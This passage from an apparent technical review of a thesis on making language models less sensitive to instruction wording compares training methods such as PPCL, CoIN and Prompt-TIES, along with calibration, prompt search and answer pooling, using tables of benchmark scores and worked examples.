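| Misspelled words | 46.3% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Replaced words | 45.0% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| Random characters added | 50.4% | 65.8% | 68.8% |
| Reworded | 52.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% |

Over the five rows, CoIN's average advantage is 2.9 points, slightly more than the 2.5 in the abstract. For reworded instructions its advantage is only 1.5 points, compared with 15.2 for the extra data. Much of the 15.2 must come from practice on the tasks, since the test used new instructions for tasks already seen in training.

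CoIN also reduced the variation between instructions, but unevenly. The standard deviation fell from 11.0 to 5.9 points for recognising paraphrases and from 9.2 to 3.9 for judging grammar, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 for natural language inference. The paper's overall standard deviations, of about 10 to 14 points, are higher than those for most individual datasets, evidently because they include differences in difficulty between datasets. They therefore aren't a good measure of sensitivity to wording.

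### The methods under the same conditions

Each paper tests its own method on its own tasks. Sadrieh trained four base models in ten ways each and tested all the resulting models on the 11 held-out datasets described earlier, using human-written PromptSource templates throughout. The thesis trained all the weights of the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, but used LoRA for the two 8-billion-parameter models. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

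The thesis lists 48 training datasets, but the main comparison seems to use only 38. PPCL and CoIN need phrasings with the same answer wording, and Sadrieh dropped any dataset with fewer than three of these. Ten of the 48 had too few, and the remaining 38 average 5.3 such phrasings, the figure given in the thesis.

Three of the ten runs used a single template per dataset. Another three used all the suitable templates but arranged them differently in the batches, the groups of examples that the model processes together:

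- **shuffled**: any mixture of examples and phrasings;
- **one at a time**: many examples under one phrasing, then the same examples under the next, as in PAFT;
- **all together**: a few examples, each under every phrasing.

The table gives the average ROUGE-L score out of 100, with the local variance on solvable examples in brackets. Lower variance means that rewording changes individual results less.

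| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single template, average of three runs | 48.2 (0.128) | 63.4 (0.036) | 51.7 (0.136) | 53.6 (0.032) |
| Shuffled | 52.2 (0.114) | 65.8 (0.031) | 54.8 (0.124) | 59.9 (0.033) |
| One at a time | 54.0 (0.115) | 64.9 (0.029) | 53.9 (0.124) | 58.0 (0.033) |
| All together | 50.4 (0.119) | 64.0 (0.034) | 54.7 (0.111) | 56.1 (0.034) |
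| PPCL | 52.1 (0.124) | 65.5 (0.022) | 51.1 (0.143) | 56.9 (0.036) |
| CoIN | 51.0 (0.119) | 64.3 (0.035) | 54.5 (0.130) | 59.4 (0.030) |

Shuffling beat the single-template average by 2.4 to 6.3 points. Its effect on local variance was smaller, with reductions of about 9% to 14% on three models and a slight increase on Qwen3 8B. Training on several templates also took more steps, because every run went through the same examples once per template. Sadrieh reports that longer training did not help in early tests, so the variety of phrasings probably explains most of the improvement.

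Training on more templates generally helped, with diminishing returns. For Qwen3 0.6B, the score rose from 52.1 with one template to 53.2 with two, 53.8 with three and 54.9 with all of them. Choosing a good template was no substitute for using more. Sadrieh trained the model once on the template that had scored best on each dataset and once on the template that had scored worst. The run with the worst templates scored higher, at 54.1 compared with 53.2.

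On Llama 3.1 8B, PPCL had the lowest local variance and the highest score with the worst template. Shuffling had a slightly higher average, and PPCL's score with the best template was the lowest of the ten runs, although the thesis says PPCL led on all metrics for this model. On both Qwen models, PPCL did worse on every measure than training on just the first template of each dataset.

CoIN was steadier, but shuffling had a higher average on all four models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Sadrieh's measurements suggest why the contrastive loss achieved so little. CoIN takes its vector from the end of the whole text, when the model has already processed the answer. Because the positive example has the same answer and the negatives have different ones, the model can lower the loss by representing the answer, without learning that two instructions are equivalent.

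The vectors fit this explanation. At the last token of the answer, CoIN separated equivalent texts from others far better than any other method. At the last token of the prompt, where the model starts answering, it was little better than the other methods on the Qwen models and worse than some on the Llama models. Sadrieh then trained the two small models with the loss moved to the end of the prompt. This separated the vectors there, but the score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 on Qwen, and local variance did not improve. Aissi and colleagues' contrastive loss did help their game-playing models with a new format, so the result may depend on the task or the kind of training.

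Each method appears to have had only one full training run per model, so small differences between rows could be due to chance. The thesis's significance tests don't account for variation between runs. The results for Qwen3 8B also need caution because Sadrieh didn't train that model's output layer and suspects this is why it behaved differently.

### When phrasings push the model in different directions

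A training step calculates a gradient, which lists how a small change in each trainable number would affect the loss. Usually the program averages the gradients of all the examples in a batch. Sadrieh instead calculated a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients of at least two phrasings had opposite signs for 57% of the trainable numbers. Averaging cancelled some of these opposing values, so the averaged gradient was about 20% shorter than the individual ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 64% of the numbers had such a conflict, and the averaged gradient was 17.5% shorter. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

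The 57% figure implies considerable agreement between the phrasings, because 94% of the numbers would have at least one conflict if the five phrasings pushed each number up or down at random. The loss of length is also consistent with the gradients' average cosine similarity of 0.54, since the average of five equally long gradients with that similarity is 20% shorter than each of them. The thesis gives no comparable figure for different examples under a single phrasing, where averaging also cancels opposing values and normally does no harm. To tell whether the conflict between phrasings matters, one has to see what happens when it is removed.

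Prompt-TIES removes it in three steps, which Sadrieh adapted from a method for merging separately trained models. Suppose that a model has five trainable numbers and that three phrasings give these gradients:

| Phrasing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 6 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −4 | −6 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | −2 | −1 |

1. **Trim.** The program sets the smallest 20% of each phrasing's values to zero. Here that is one value per row: the 1 in column 5 for A, the 1 in column 4 for B, and the −1 in column 5 for C.
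2. **Choose a sign.** It adds up what is left in each column and keeps the sign of the total. The totals are 9, 7, −4, 1 and 3, so column 3 is negative and the others are positive.
3. **Average the values that agree.** In column 2, it averages 6 and 5 and ignores the −4. In column 3, it averages −2 and −6 and ignores the 4.

| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 3 | 2.3 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
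| Prompt-TIES | 3 | 5.5 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

The two methods give the same result in the first column, where the phrasings agree. Where the phrasings disagree, an ordinary average makes a small change, while Prompt-TIES makes a large one in the direction with more total weight. In columns 4 and 5, a single phrasing determines the change.

Prompt-DARE differs only in how it trims. It sets each gradient value to zero with a probability of 20%, whatever its size, and divides the rest by 0.8 to keep the expected value the same. For example, a value of 4 becomes either 0 or 5. Both methods have to hold one gradient per phrasing in memory, so Sadrieh divides the gradients among several processors.

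The right baseline for both is the "all together" run, which uses the same batches but averages the gradients as usual. Scores and local variances are as in the earlier table.

| Merging method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B (LoRA) | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B (LoRA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 50.4 (0.119) | 64.0 (0.034) | 54.7 (0.111) | 56.1 (0.034) |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 (0.067) | 64.3 (0.026) | 54.1 (0.056) | 55.0 (0.034) |
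| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 (0.063) | 63.7 (0.029) | 54.0 (0.056) | 54.6 (0.033) |

On the two small models, local variance falls by 44% to 50%. Prompt-TIES lowers the average score by about half a point compared with this baseline, but on Llama 3.2 1B it scores 4 points below the one-at-a-time schedule. The gap between the best and worst templates hardly changes, so the benefit is limited to individual examples.

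How much Prompt-TIES reduces local variance depends on how answers are scored. At the thesis's ROUGE-L threshold, even a wrong answer can make an example count as solvable. When an example needs a perfect score to count, the method lowers local variance by 25% on Llama 3.2 1B and 35% on Qwen3 0.6B. Under rank scoring, which ignores what the model would write, the reductions are only 11% and 2%. The method may mostly stabilise how these models write their answers, with less effect on which option they rank highest.

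On the six COPA examples mentioned earlier, the Prompt-TIES version of Llama 3.2 1B gave the same answer under all seven templates in four cases. In one of those four it was wrong every time, predicting that a newly engaged couple would spend time apart. Correct answers rose from 20 out of 42 with the shuffled model to 29 with Prompt-TIES. But these were the examples on which the shuffled model varied most, so almost any other model would look more consistent on them.

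Prompt-TIES largely loses its advantage with LoRA. It reduces local variance by 23% on Llama 3.1 8B, but PPCL does better, and on Qwen3 8B it changes almost nothing. Sadrieh suggests this is because LoRA updates don't share a coordinate system, a known problem when merging separately trained LoRA models. That explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because all the gradients in a step here belong to the same LoRA matrices. The two larger models also started with much lower variance. The comparison doesn't include a small model trained with LoRA or a large one trained in full, so it's unclear whether LoRA or model size is responsible.

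### What does PPCL's failure suggest about soft prompts?

The thesis left out soft prompts, although it notes that Sun and colleagues use an objective similar to PPCL's. If penalising different outputs works only on tasks like those in training, a soft prompt trained that way should have the same weakness. Sadrieh measured how much the models' output distributions differed between phrasings and concluded that PPCL does have this weakness. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergences for the first token of the answer, both for PPCL and for the "all together" run, which uses the same batches without the consistency term.

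| Model | Training tasks: without the term | Training tasks: PPCL | New tasks: without the term | New tasks: PPCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

On both Llama models, PPCL made the outputs more alike on new examples of the training tasks and less alike on new tasks. But the improvement on the training tasks was small, and on Qwen3 0.6B there was none, so little could carry over to new tasks. PPCL's learning rate was also twice that of the run without the term on Llama 3.1 8B, where PPCL did best, and a third of it on Qwen3 0.6B, where PPCL did worst.

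The consistency term may have been too weak. Sadrieh gave it the same weight as the cross-entropy, after trying four weights on one model. Sun and colleagues gave theirs four times the weight of the cross-entropy, and they used the KL divergence, which is usually larger than the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Sadrieh used. In the one-token example, their consistency term would be about 17 times as strong relative to the cross-entropy as Sadrieh's.

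Training fewer parameters could help or hurt. A model with a billion trainable weights can learn to give consistent answers on the tasks and phrasings it was trained on without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A soft prompt has only 61,000 to 122,000 parameters and is the same for every task, so it has less room for such specific fixes, and what it learns may be more likely to transfer. But what it learns may also be cruder, such as a general tendency to pick one of the listed options, which would fit the soft prompt's large gain on nonsensical instructions. The results for the two LoRA models, which have far fewer trainable parameters than fully fine-tuned models, are inconclusive because PPCL had the lowest local variance on one and the highest on the other.

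The two studies also start from different models. Sadrieh's models had no instruction tuning, so they had to learn to follow instructions and to be consistent at the same time. Flan-T5 and Alpaca could already follow instructions, so the soft prompt only had to adjust how they did so.

More directly, Sun and colleagues tested their soft prompts on the students' instructions for tasks outside the soft-prompt training data, and the variation between phrasings fell. This is evidence of the transfer that PPCL lacked, though it comes from one soft prompt per model and from rank scoring. PPCL's effect differed between models, which is a reason to doubt that soft prompts would reduce the variation on every model. Training soft prompts with and without the KL term on these four models, and testing them on the same 11 datasets, would test this.

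### Methods that leave training alone

Someone who can't train the model can still change how they use it. Sadrieh reviews three kinds of methods for doing this but doesn't test them against the training methods.

Calibration corrects a model's preference for certain answers. In contextual calibration (Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the user first runs the instruction on an input with no content, such as "N/A". Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. If a real question gets 0.55 and 0.45, dividing these by the first pair gives 0.92 and 1.13, so the corrected answer is "no". This takes only a few extra queries for each instruction, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. Batch Calibration (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the preference from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs.

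Calibration might have helped with the largest losses in Sun and colleagues' study. If Alpaca-7B did choose the same verdict for nearly every VitaminC claim, it made the kind of error that calibration corrects. Calibration would help less with a model whose answers change from question to question without favouring any option.

Prompt search looks for a wording that works well. COPLE, a 2024 method, replaces words in an instruction one after another and keeps the changes that improve results on a set of sample tasks. BATprompt (2025) alters the input and has the model revise the prompt until it works despite the changes. Trying 20 wordings on 100 labelled examples takes 2,000 runs, but later queries for the same task need no extra computation. The search has to start again for a new task, and usually for a new model. It also can't help where different examples need different wordings.

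Pooling means asking each question in several phrasings and combining the answers. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora and colleagues, 2022) turns each input into several question-and-answer prompts and estimates how reliable each prompt is to decide how much weight its answer gets. The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly under 70% of phrasings, and its errors are independent, a vote over five phrasings is right 84% of the time. Two people who each pool five phrasings of their own would get the same answer 73% of the time, compared with 58% if each used one.

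Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote over five phrasings is right only 32% of the time. Pooling also multiplies the computation for every query by the number of phrasings. Self-consistency, a similar method, takes a vote over several answers to one phrasing. This reduces the effect of randomness in the model's reasoning, but if the phrasing itself causes the error, most of the answers will be wrong in the same way.

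| Method | Cost of training | Cost per new task | Cost per query | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many phrasings, PPCL, CoIN, Prompt-TIES | 6 to 10 hours on one to four processors in the thesis | none | none | the model's weights |
| Soft prompt with KL | about 1,000 examples and their paraphrases | none, if one prompt serves all tasks | 10 to 30 extra vectors | the model's weights |
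| Calibration | none | a few queries per instruction | almost none | output probabilities |
| Prompt search | none | often thousands of runs, usually with labelled examples | none | text output, for some methods |
| Pooling | none | writing the phrasings | one run per phrasing | text output |

For most commercial models, that leaves users with pooling and the kinds of prompt search that need only text.
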